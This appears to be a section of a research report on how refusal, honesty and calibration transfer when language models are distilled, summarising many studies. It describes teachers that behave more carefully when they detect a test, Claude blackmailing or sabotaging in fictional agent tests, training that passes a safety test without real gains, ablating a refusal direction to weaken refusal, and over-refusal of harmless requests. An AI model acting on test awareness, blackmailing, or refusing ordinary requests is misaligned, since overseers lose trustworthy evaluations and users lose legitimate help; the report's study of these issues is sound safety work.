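A mathematical proof could in principle replace the test. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) defines two kinds of equivalence between networks: their outputs differ by less than a fixed amount, or their top choices are the same. Either must hold for every input in a stated set, including rare inputs whose effect an average could hide. The paper lists distillation among the uses. It also proves that checking for identical top choices is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Teuber and colleagues had proved the same for the fixed-amount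 version in 2021. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) reports that it took 89 hours to bound the difference in output between a teacher with 4.2 million parameters and a student with 67,000, both far smaller than the smallest of Apple's new language models, which has 3 billion.

### A student that refuses by keyword

Suppose the teacher refuses requests based on the user's inferred intent, while the student has learned to refuse any request containing words such as "bomb" or "poison". On a test set full of those words, both refuse 98% of harmful requests. By the definition above, the student has inherited the property on that range if distillation caused the student's refusals.

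It may seem too generous to say that a student that refuses based on keywords has inherited the property. It will help someone who avoids the obvious words, and will refuse a parent who asks which garden plants could poison a toddler. It is better to state a wider range of requests that includes rephrased ones, and to add a separate limit on over-refusal. The keyword student then fails, whatever its internal workings. Requiring the student to refuse for the same reasons as the teacher would be very hard to check, and a student with different reasons might be just as safe.

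There is some evidence that students take shortcuts of this kind. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled language models of up to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Students often became more accurate without reproducing the teacher's reasoning steps. This evidence is only suggestive, because they measured similarity by overlap in wording, and a student could reason as the teacher does in different words. None of the tasks involved refusal.

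### A student too weak to recognise a hazard

Suppose the teacher refuses a series of innocent-looking laboratory questions because it knows enough chemistry to see that they lead to a nerve agent. The student doesn't know the chemistry, so it might also be unable to give useful answers. In that case it would pass a test that counts usable help, but only out of ignorance, and it would have passed without learning from the teacher. If its developer later connects it to a search engine, it may become able to help but still not see why it shouldn't.

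The worse case is a student that can help with a dangerous request without recognising the danger. A user could supply a dangerous protocol and ask for a translation, or ask for a piece of malicious software one harmless-looking function at a time. Translating the protocol or writing each function may be easier than recognising what the work is for. More examples of the teacher refusing won't fix this if the student can't tell which new requests resemble them. Some refusals therefore require a minimum level of ability, which a small student may lack. A better teacher may not help either. Pathmanathan and Huang found that larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but didn't reliably produce safer students.

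### A teacher that noticed the test

Finally, suppose the teacher refuses 98% of harmful requests in tests but only 80% in ordinary use, because it often recognises a test and behaves more carefully. A student that copies it perfectly will also refuse 98% in tests and 80% after release. The transfer has worked, but nobody had verified the property that matters, the teacher's refusal rate in ordinary use.

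A student that is less able than its teacher to recognize tests could turn out better or worse than the teacher. If its training data came from prompts that looked like tests, it might learn to refuse 98% of the time everywhere. If the data came from ordinary traffic, it might learn to refuse only 80% of the time and fail a test that its teacher passed. If the student's test score matches the teacher's, the score can't show whether the student refuses consistently or has copied the teacher's inconsistency.

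At least one model can already tell when it is being tested. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes the model as "observant enough to correctly assess when it is in a testing environment". A teacher's good score therefore needs some evidence that the teacher would behave the same way outside tests, even though this description doesn't show that Gemini refuses more often during tests.

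### Which results can stand in for a test of the student

A student can in principle inherit refusal, because a teacher can demonstrate it in its outputs and the student can learn it if it is capable enough. Each student still needs its own measurement. The main exception is a finding that the teacher lacks a dangerous capability.

| Property | Can the student inherit it? | What to establish for the student |
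|---|---|---|
| Refusing hazards that the student can recognise | Yes | Refusal rate on the stated range, and over-refusal |
| Refusing hazards that take expertise to recognise | Only if it has the expertise | Whether it recognises the hazard, then its refusal rate |
| Lacking a dangerous capability | It doesn't need to | That it is no more capable than the teacher in that area |
| Protection by external safeguards | No | New safeguards, tested with the student |

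Google DeepMind already treats capability and refusal differently. Its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) says that Flash is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which had not reached any of the company's critical levels of dangerous capability, so it "can rely on results reported for Gemini 3 Pro". This argument requires only that Flash be no stronger than Pro in the dangerous capabilities, not that the two models agree. But the company measured content safety and unjustified refusals on Flash itself.

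The capability argument fails when a small model becomes more capable than the one it relies on. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.7 Flash separately for dangerous capabilities. The model was better than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro at understanding its own situation. It also reached the company's alert thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not the critical levels.

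European rules contain a broader version of the shortcut. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models can follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lets them skip independent external testing of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and its benchmark scores must be at most negligibly higher than the assessed model's. There must also be no known differences, including in the model's tendencies and safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

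A student's developer could use the teacher as the reference model if it knows enough about the teacher. Under the code, a developer counts as knowing enough if it has the weights and everything else needed for a full assessment. A developer that buys only the teacher's text would have to show this some other way. The limit on benchmark scores makes sense for dangerous capabilities, where lower is safer, but it doesn't detect a loss of refusal. The code covers that loss only through known differences and other reasonable grounds for concern. A developer that never measured the student's refusals would have a poor defence in saying that it knew of no difference, because published experiments have made a loss of refusal easy to foresee in a distilled model.

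## Why refusal weakens in distillation and how to keep it

A student can lose much of its refusal behaviour even when every request in its training data is harmless. Budathoki and colleagues showed this with three small models that already refused most harmful requests: a Llama with 3 billion parameters, a Gemma with 2 billion and a Qwen with 3 billion. They trained each one on about 11,400 ordinary instructions, and its teacher was a larger model from the same family. The training loss gave equal weight to matching the reference answers and to forward KL divergence from the teacher.

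Some students trained in chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's turn from the model's. Others trained on the same instructions in a plain format without the markers. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the same models without a teacher. They then tested every student in chat format on several collections of harmful requests, including HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

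| Student and test | Before training | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain format | No teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 39.8 | 29.8 | 22.5 |
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 | 28.7 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 19.6 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 51.4 | 19.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 30.8 | 17.8 | 31.9 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.0 | 34.9 | 41.7 |

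The measured loss of refusal varies greatly between tests. Chat-format distillation tripled the Gemma student's rate of complying with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench, but raised it only from 0 to 4% on AdvBench. A developer could therefore make the same distillation look nearly harmless or severely damaging by choosing the test.

In most rows, the chat-format student trained without a teacher did about as badly as the distilled one. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from further training on harmless data, and a teacher that refuses well doesn't prevent it. The main exception is the Llama student on HarmBench, where distillation did much more damage than plain fine-tuning.

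### The role of the prompt format

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's prompt format is the main cause of the loss. They tested this by giving the teacher and the student different formats. The next table shows the change in attack success rate, in percentage points, compared with the untrained student.

| Teacher's format | Student's format | Llama, HarmBench | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
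|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | +17.6 | +0.6 | +2.7 | +3.1 |
| Chat | Plain | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Plain | Chat | +1.3 | +1.6 | +1.2 | +2.3 |
| Chat | Chat | +27.6 | +4.1 | +8.0 | +35.3 |

These numbers don't support the conclusion. Putting only the student in chat format raised the rate by at most 2.3 points. The large rises all occurred when teacher and student used the same format, nearly always chat. The one large rise in plain format, for Llama on HarmBench, disappeared with reverse KL, so it may be specific to that run or loss. The chat-format rise shrank with reverse KL but remained.

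The Gemma student lost its refusals when it trained in chat format with no teacher, but kept them when a plain-format teacher was added. Oddly, the format mismatch protected the student. Perhaps the mismatched students learned less from the training, but this is a guess because the comparison includes no usefulness scores for them.

Fine-tuning may also have weakened the teachers' own refusals. One of the paper's tables describes the teachers as fine-tuned, and in a separate experiment, chat-format fine-tuning on the instructions raised the larger Gemma model's SORRY-Bench rate from 12% to 46%. If that fine-tuned model was the teacher, its student could have learned to refuse less as well.

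Budathoki and colleagues suggest training the student in plain format and deploying it in chat format, but this gives up much of the benefit of distillation. On a measure of overlap with reference answers, the Llama student's score rose from 19.8 to 24.8 with plain-format training and to 29.0 with chat-format training. The Gemma student's score rose from 22.4 to 23.6 with plain-format training and to 30.2 with chat-format training. The protection also depends on the format used at deployment, which anyone with the model's weights can choose. The Gemma student trained in plain format had a SORRY-Bench rate of 41% when tested in plain format, compared with 20% before distillation.

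### Training on the teacher's refusals

Adding the teacher's refusals to the training data can make a student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini. They used LoRA to train three students on its answers, then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages. The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of these.

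All three students became less safe in the main run. The Gemma student's attack success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, and a Qwen student's from 5.7% to 8.3%. Both increases recurred in repeated runs with different random seeds. A Llama student's rate rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, which was not statistically significant. Training all of Gemma's parameters instead of using LoRA gave 19.8%, so LoRA did not cause the increase. A larger Gemma student, with 12 billion parameters, also got worse, by 6.8 points.

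The Qwen student's attack success rate rose partly because the model became more fluent. Before training, it answered 87% of the Swahili prompts with irrelevant or unintelligible text, which counts as neither safe nor unsafe. After training, it gave fewer such answers, and the share of unsafe answers rose by about the same amount. A student's attack success rate can therefore rise because the student has become more capable, even if it refuses as often as before.

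Richer access to the teacher may not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues cite an anonymous study, then under review, in which logit distillation damaged safety more than training on text did. In Budathoki and colleagues' controls, adding the teacher's probabilities made Llama much worse on HarmBench but made little difference to Qwen.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

Researchers had already seen signs of the problem in 2025, after DeepSeek released six smaller models distilled from its reasoning model R1. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared these students with ordinary chat models from the same families. On average, the students refused 59.4% of risky Chinese questions, and the chat models refused 60.7%. But the students gave fewer harmful answers, 3.1% against 5.6%. The students can have lower rates of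 both because many answers that aren't refusals are harmless.

This is a before-and-after comparison for only one of the six students, the largest, which started from the chat model Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek started the other five from plain pre-trained models rather than their chat versions. Two studies disagree about the largest student.

In the Chinese study, distillation made this model safer. Refusals rose from 52.5% to 55.1%, and harmful answers fell from 6.9% to 3.5%. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found it less safe after distillation on all four of their tests. Its share of safe responses fell from 52.9% to 46.0% on a broad test based on company policies and government rules, and from 70.4% to 43.2% on requests to run malicious code. It also became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous,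 and its full compliance with them fell from 96.8% to 94.8%.

The two studies used different languages and topics, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Three of Zhou and colleagues' four tests covered cyberattacks and phishing, while the Chinese questions covered topics such as discrimination and social values. Even within Zhou and colleagues' broad test, the distilled model did 11 points better than Llama on hate and toxicity but over 20 points worse on security risks. The Chinese team suggests that the large amount of Chinese text in DeepSeek's training data helped the Llama models understand the questions.

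A student can keep roughly the same overall refusal rate while refusing different things. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) compared which test items small distilled models and a reference model refused, and found correlations from −0.10 to 0.60. In 12 of 19 distilled configurations, the correlation was below 0.37, the lowest value among controls fine-tuned without a teacher. Random variation between runs lowers all these figures, so even a perfect copy would score below 1.

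### Possible causes

The simplest explanation for the losses in Budathoki and colleagues' students is that their training data lacked refusals. Training rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests, and nothing in the data stopped that helpfulness from spreading to harmful ones. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared a small Qwen model with a copy given extra safety instructions, using 500 harmful requests. The two differed most in the first ten tokens of the answer, especially on openings such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly". A small shift toward such openings may therefore be enough to make a student more likely to comply.

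The multilingual training set consisted of a safe teacher's answers to harmful prompts, so missing refusals can't explain that result. Zhang and colleagues partly attribute it to borderline refusals. Instead of declining, o1-mini often wrote a careful answer that stayed just within safe limits, for instance about a controversial historical event or inside an unsafe role-play. Another model classified 33.1% of o1-mini's answers as borderline and 57.2% as simple refusals. A small student trained on thousands of alarming requests followed by long, substantive answers may learn to answer such requests without learning where the teacher stops.

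Changes inside the student offer another explanation. The refusal direction is a direction in a model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. To find it in a given layer, researchers take the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of request:

$$r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\| \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}} \|}$$

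Pushing a model's activations along $r$ makes it refuse more, and pushing them in the opposite direction makes it refuse less. König and colleagues used the opposite direction to weaken refusal in their teacher models.

Budathoki and colleagues compared this direction before and after distillation using cosine similarity, where 1 means no change. The similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama after chat-format distillation, and at least 0.97 for all three after plain-format distillation. In the chat-format Gemma student, harmful and harmless requests were also less than half as far apart along the direction as before distillation.

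This fits Gemma well but Llama badly, because Llama's HarmBench rate rose by 17.6 points after plain-format distillation although its refusal direction had hardly moved. The harmless requests used in the measurement also came from the training dataset, so some of the movement may only reflect the student's familiarity with them. Direct interventions give better evidence that the direction matters. Removing it from the chat-format students raised the attack success rate on 40 harmful requests from 25% to 62.5% for Gemma and from 20% to 55% for Qwen. Llama's rate fell, but only because many of its answers became incoherent.

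Zhang and colleagues consider forgetting the most important cause. Training on a narrow task can overwrite what a model learned earlier, and their students also got worse at school mathematics, losing 4.6 to 7.8 percentage points. But a model that forgets mathematics doesn't always become less safe. When they removed the borderline refusals from the data, Llama became safer than it had been at the start and still lost 8.9 points in mathematics.

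### Choosing which refusals to copy

Zhang and colleagues' simplest remedy was to train only on the simple refusals.

| Student | Attack success rate (%): before / all answers / simple refusals | Mathematics score (%): before / all answers / simple refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 12.5 / 13.9 / 5.9 | 70.4 / 62.6 / 61.5 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 5.0 / 21.6 / 12.0 | 60.6 / 53.0 / 55.3 |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 5.7 / 8.3 / 4.0 | 92.1 / 87.5 / 87.7 |

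Curation turned a loss of safety into a gain for two of the three students, but it prevented none of Llama's loss in mathematics and very little of Qwen's. A smaller dataset may do less harm whatever it contains, so training another student on a random sample the same size as the curated set would better test whether the borderline answers caused the loss of safety.

The student probably also learns to over-refuse. The training prompts were all meant to provoke unsafe answers, so a student could score well by refusing anything that resembled them. Zhang and colleagues tested mathematics rather than harmless requests, so they could have missed this. The borderline answers they removed may be the ones that teach a model to discuss sensitive subjects safely. Without them, the usual harmless examples in the training data matter more.

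### Reasoning about a written policy

o1-mini's careful answers gave the students the result of its reasoning but not the reasoning itself. Deliberative alignment, a method introduced by OpenAI researchers, supplies both. Pathmanathan and Huang describe a version in which a reasoning model teaches a weaker one:

1. The developer collects harmful and harmless prompts and labels each with a category, such as self-harm or privacy.
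2. The teacher receives a prompt together with the written policy for its category, and writes out its reasoning before answering.
3. A separate safety model removes bad examples.
4. The developer deletes the policy from each remaining example and trains the student to produce the reasoning and the answer from the prompt alone.
5. The developer may then add reinforcement learning, with a safety model scoring the answers.

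The student should learn to recall the relevant rule and apply it without needing a long policy in every prompt. This may affect its answers, since Zhou and colleagues observed that R1 models usually refuse if their written reasoning identifies a request as unsafe, and comply if it doesn't.

Pathmanathan and Huang tried seven teachers with six students. Safety did not transfer reliably, even from the larger teachers or after reinforcement learning. The students were also inconsistent. Many harmful requests that got an unsafe answer on a single try got safe answers more than half the time when the researchers sampled eight answers to each.

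The unsafe answers seem to come from the student's original training. The distilled student's internal activations were closer to those of the student before distillation when it gave an unsafe answer than when it gave a safe one. Distillation seems to have left the student unchanged in these cases rather than damaged it.

Pathmanathan and Huang used this resemblance to choose among the eight answers, keeping the one whose activations were least like the original student's. This cut attack success rates by 28 to 35% on average across three tests, but it also reduced scores by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge. The developer also has to generate eight answers and run both versions of the student. Deliberative alignment can itself reduce the student's general ability if the teacher is weak. A student with 14 billion parameters lost 48 to 57% of its general ability after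 learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion.

To use this method under a contract, a company needs access to the teacher's reasoning or permission to have the teacher write reasoning for training. The right to use the teacher's final answers isn't enough.

### Reasons and cases

The strongest evidence that explanations help comes from a different kind of safety behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop Claude from misbehaving when it acts as an agent. The tests put the model in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

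The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 cases that closely resembled the test and in which the assistant behaved well, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers with an extra instruction encouraging the model to think about its ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still behaved well in all the training cases, but the new answers explained why more often. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, or about 1% with a larger dataset of 85 million tokens.

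A third dataset replaced these cases with conversations in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave advice based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens of cases, and the resulting model also did best in a broader automated audit. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score much more than it improved behaviour elsewhere, so a student's developer could use such training to pass an agreed safety test without making the student much safer.

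The effect of reasons is hard to separate from the effect of better answers. The advice dataset worked only after Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely; without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%. Both versions contained advice, so having the assistant discuss ethics wasn't enough.

The results are encouraging for distillation but indirect. Kutasov and colleagues tested misconduct by an agent rather than refusal of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote much of the data they trained it on, so it could presumably follow the reasoning. A phone-sized model that learns from a much larger one may not, and Pathmanathan and Huang's student models still gave unsafe answers after learning to write out safety reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, but they give no figures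 for lost capability or over-refusal.

### Using the student's own refusals

Some newer methods replace the stronger teacher with a modified copy of the student for the safety part of training. The theory is that a model that already sometimes refuses needs only to do so more consistently. A student trained this way hasn't inherited its refusals from the large teacher under the definition of inheritance used earlier, but it may still meet the required threshold.

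Fu and colleagues' method, OPSA, is a form of on-policy distillation. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student with an added instruction to be safe on harmful requests or helpful on harmless ones. The student never sees this instruction. To choose the safety instruction, the researchers tried 30 candidates and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer from the copy into a safe one. Among the instructions they tested further, the success rate ranged from 9% to 78%. Instructions with higher rates always produced safer students, with no matching rise in over-refusal.

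Two of the five models in this study were DeepSeek's distilled students, so it directly tests whether refusal can be repaired after distillation. OPSA balanced safety and reasoning better than training on safe answers from a larger model did. The biggest gain, 8.85 points, was for DeepSeek's smallest student.

*EOPSA* (2026) points out two weaknesses in the method. The copy's guidance breaks down late in an answer if the student has started badly, and the added instruction changes the copy's style as well as its safety, so the student learns irrelevant habits. *PolicyAlign* (2026) gives the copy a written policy and reports 88.8% compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous. That is better than other training methods it tested, but a student that fails to help with about one in nine such requests would still annoy many users.

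*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) builds its teacher without instructions, by adding the refusal direction to the activations of a copy of the student. This teacher refuses at least 96% of harmless requests, and one version declined to explain how to clean a showerhead because this could harm the user's health. The method therefore has to teach the student to refuse harmful requests without also teaching it to refuse harmless ones.

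Li and colleagues first let the teacher refuse 160 harmless requests and compare its token probabilities with the original model's. They select the 50 tokens that the refusal direction most consistently makes more likely, such as "Sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". The student then writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful requests, and the loss compares it with the teacher only on the selected tokens $S$:

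$$L = \sum_{v \in S} q_v \log \frac{q_v}{p_v}$$

where $q_v$ and $p_v$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token $v$. Leaving out the other tokens has a side effect. The full reverse KL is lowest when the student matches the teacher, but this partial sum is lowest when the student gives each selected token only $1/e$, or about 37%, of the teacher's probability. Li and colleagues stop after 25 updates, so this may not matter in practice, but longer training wouldn't necessarily produce more refusals.

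The next table gives results before and after SafeSteer, as percentages. Capability is an average over five tests. At temperature 0, the model always picks its most probable token.

| Student | Attack success rate, temperature 0 | Capability, temperature 0 | Capability, temperature 1 | Refusals of ordinary harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 2.9 → 0.9 | 71.7 → 71.4 | 71.3 → 71.1 | 2.2 → 4.0 |
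| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4.6 → 1.5 | 68.9 → 69.2 | 68.5 → 67.7 | 1.4 → 2.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 5.3 → 4.1 | 63.6 → 62.9 | 60.1 → 55.6 | 2.1 → 2.2 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 3.8 → 3.5 | 63.6 → 63.2 | 60.2 → 60.1 | 1.6 → 1.2 |

SafeSteer helped the Qwen models much more than the Llamas. Performance fell only slightly at temperature 0, but the smaller Llama lost 4.5 points at temperature 1, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 35.4% to 23.8%. Both Qwen models refused nearly twice as many harmless requests as before, though from a low level. Those requests were everyday ones, and requests that merely sound dangerous would be a harder test.

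The results are sensitive to the choice of tokens. When Li and colleagues used the original model instead of the steered teacher to select them, most were line breaks, and the success rate of attacks on the larger Llama rose from 1% to 75% on one test.

All four models refused well to begin with, and Li and colleagues warn that SafeSteer depends on this. A student already damaged by distillation may no longer have a usable refusal direction, but its developer could save the direction before distilling. Budathoki and colleagues offer limited support for this idea. When they added the original model's direction to their plain-format students, attack success rates on 40 requests fell from 7.5–15% to 0–5%. They didn't try it on the more badly damaged chat-format students.

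### Safety training after distillation

A developer can also distil for capability first and then repeat ordinary safety training. Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom did this with DeepSeek's students, using about 50,000 examples. Some dealt with risky requests, and others contained step-by-step reasoning to protect the students' main ability. Refusals of risky questions rose on average from 59.4% to 66.9%, above the 60.7% of the comparison chat models, and harmful answers fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. (The paper gives a gain in refusals of 18.39 points for the whole R1 series, including R1 itself, but its own table shows 8.39.)

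These models are marketed for their reasoning, which declined only modestly. Scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points in coding and by at most 3.1 in mathematics, while some science scores improved. The team didn't measure over-refusal. Since the students now refused more than the chat models had, some of the improvement in refusal could be indiscriminate caution.

Any developer with the weights and suitable data can use this approach, because it needs no access to the large teacher. A licensed developer could get better data from the teacher's owner, including the policies and prompts used in the teacher's safety training. In either case, the developer has to do safety training after the last round of capability training or test again, because even harmless data can weaken refusals.

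## Whether honesty carries over

When a teacher refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, its student can safely copy the refusal, because the right response doesn't depend on what the student knows. Whether an answer is honest, however, does depend on that. A teacher may correctly state that Punta Gorda is the capital of the Toledo District in Belize, but a student that never learned this should say that it doesn't know. It would be wrong for the student to imitate the teacher's answer unless it can learn the fact.

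### The parts of honesty

Honesty covers several behaviours, and a student can gain one while losing another.

| Part | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The share of answers, or of separate claims in a long answer, that are true |
| Calibration | Whether answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time |
| Admitting ignorance | How often the model declines questions it can't answer, and how often it declines ones it can |
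| Resisting flattery | How often it drops a correct answer to agree with the user (sycophancy) |
| Truthful reports about itself | Whether its account of its work and reasoning matches what it did |

A model can be wrong in good faith, so accuracy isn't strictly a form of honesty, but the other parts of honesty are hard to judge without it. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models admit ignorance. It counts "I don't know", expressions of high uncertainty and objections to a faulty question, but not a direct answer without adequate caveats.

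Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into groups $b$ with similar confidence and computing the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \left| \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \right|$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in group $b$. Comparing only the averages can mislead. Suppose a model is 90% confident in half its answers and 50% confident in the rest, and is right 70% of the time in both halves. Its average confidence equals its accuracy, but its calibration error is 0.20.

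### Copying a teacher that knows more

Suppose a teacher knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions and declines the other 10. Its student knows only 60, all of them among the teacher's 90, and its guesses are always wrong. One version of the student copies the teacher's pattern of answering. For another version, the developer replaces the teacher's answer in the training data with "I don't know" wherever the student doesn't know the answer.

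| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when it answers | Agrees with the teacher on whether to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100% | – |
| Student that copies the pattern | 60 | 30 | 10 | 67% | 100% |
| Relabelled student, ideal | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 70% |
| Relabelled student, imperfect | 50 | 10 | 40 | 83% | 70% |

The imperfect student declines 10 questions it could answer and guesses at 10 that only the teacher can answer. It is still more honest than the student that copies the teacher's pattern, but it would rank lower on a test of agreement with the teacher.

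The student might memorise the facts in its training data, but that data can't include everything the teacher knows. When the student meets new questions, it carries over the habit of giving a specific, confident answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier research in which fine-tuned models' responses to unfamiliar questions mimicked the responses to unfamiliar examples in their training data. If those training responses are confident, the model learns to guess.

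Logit distillation has the same problem, because the teacher's probabilities reflect the teacher's uncertainty rather than the student's. Conversely, a student with specialist training may be able to answer correctly some questions that its teacher declines, and copying the teacher would train it to decline them too.

*R-Tuning* (2023) was an early method for relabelling training data according to which questions the model can already answer correctly. The teacher's owner can't prepare such labels in advance for every buyer, because they depend on what each student can answer.

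### Evidence from fine-tuning

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained Llama models on ChatGPT's answers, mostly taken from conversations users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 17 to 10 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20 to 15 for the 13-billion-parameter model. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to at least 98%, ChatGPT's own level. The students' text also became less toxic, so a student can become less harmful and less accurate at the same time.

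The lower scores don't prove that the students had learned to guess. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training data was a poor fit for the test, and training on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the test's style raised the scores to 22 and 27. But they also repeat other researchers' conjecture that imitating a better-informed model trains the student to guess.

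Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested that conjecture on Google's PaLM 2. They sorted short factual questions by whether the model could already answer them, then varied the share of unknown facts in its training data. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and they did little harm if training stopped early. After 50 passes through data in which half the facts were unknown, accuracy on new questions had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8%. When all the training facts were unknown, the model scored 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes on questions it had reliably answered before training. After 50 passes through only well-known facts, it still scored 98.4%.

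After the unknown half of the answers was replaced with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all the questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, while right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. That trade-off is good for a medical assistant, but perhaps not for uses where a wrong answer does little harm.

The training answers in that experiment were short and came from a database. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) worked with the long answers that assistants usually give. Their method splits each training answer into separate claims and turns each claim into five questions for the untrained model. If the model can't recall a claim consistently, another model rewrites the answer without it, or replaces the answer with a refusal if too little remains.

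The paper's most informative experiment varied only the share of factual claims in the training data that a small Qwen3 model already knew. Every version had the same 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The model then wrote biographies of 500 people.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies declined | Supported claims in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
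| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The refusals alone didn't teach the model when to decline. It did so often only if the ordinary training answers also stayed within its knowledge. Removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little, since the 50% version did hardly better than the 0% version. The training answers came from volunteers, not a teacher model, but there is no obvious reason why facts unfamiliar to the student would do less harm coming from a teacher.

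The full method also made the model decline too often. On a set of questions, half of them about things that don't exist, it declined 79% of that half, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's figures imply that refusals of answerable questions also rose, from about 24% to about 47%. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) gives two reasons why relabelling causes this. Very similar questions can receive opposite labels, and the student may learn an answer during training while the label is still "I don't know". A developer would therefore need to recheck the student's knowledge during training.

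### Accuracy in distilled reasoning models

DeepSeek's distilled models show that a teacher can become more accurate while its students become less accurate. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with the models they came from, or the nearest available version, on two sets of factual questions.

| Model | SimpleQA, before → after | TriviaQA, before → after |
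|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also found more false answers from models trained on R1's reasoning, on three other tests.

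The knowledge gap probably explains only part of this. Yao and colleagues compared finished models whose training differed in many ways. R1 had reinforcement learning, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that its students had none. Some errors also came from the reasoning itself. A smaller distilled Qwen model kept repeating a flawed line of thought in 17.9% of its wrong TriviaQA answers.

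Distillation can also widen the knowledge gap. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found that an uncertain teacher gives less probability to the correct answer. For the facts the teacher was least sure of, training the student to match the teacher's probabilities pushed it towards the correct answer only about half as strongly as ordinary training on the text did. A student trained this way may reason fluently about a subject while knowing few of its rarer facts.

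### Calibration

An overconfident teacher tends to produce an overconfident student. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher answered multiple-choice questions with 74.5% average confidence and 44.7% accuracy. After logit distillation, its student had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. The researchers then trained a small classifier on the teacher's internal activations and used its probabilities as the student's targets instead. The new student had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy, which reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 21 points to 6. This method requires access to the teacher's activations, so a developer couldn't use it under a contract that provides only text or token probabilities.

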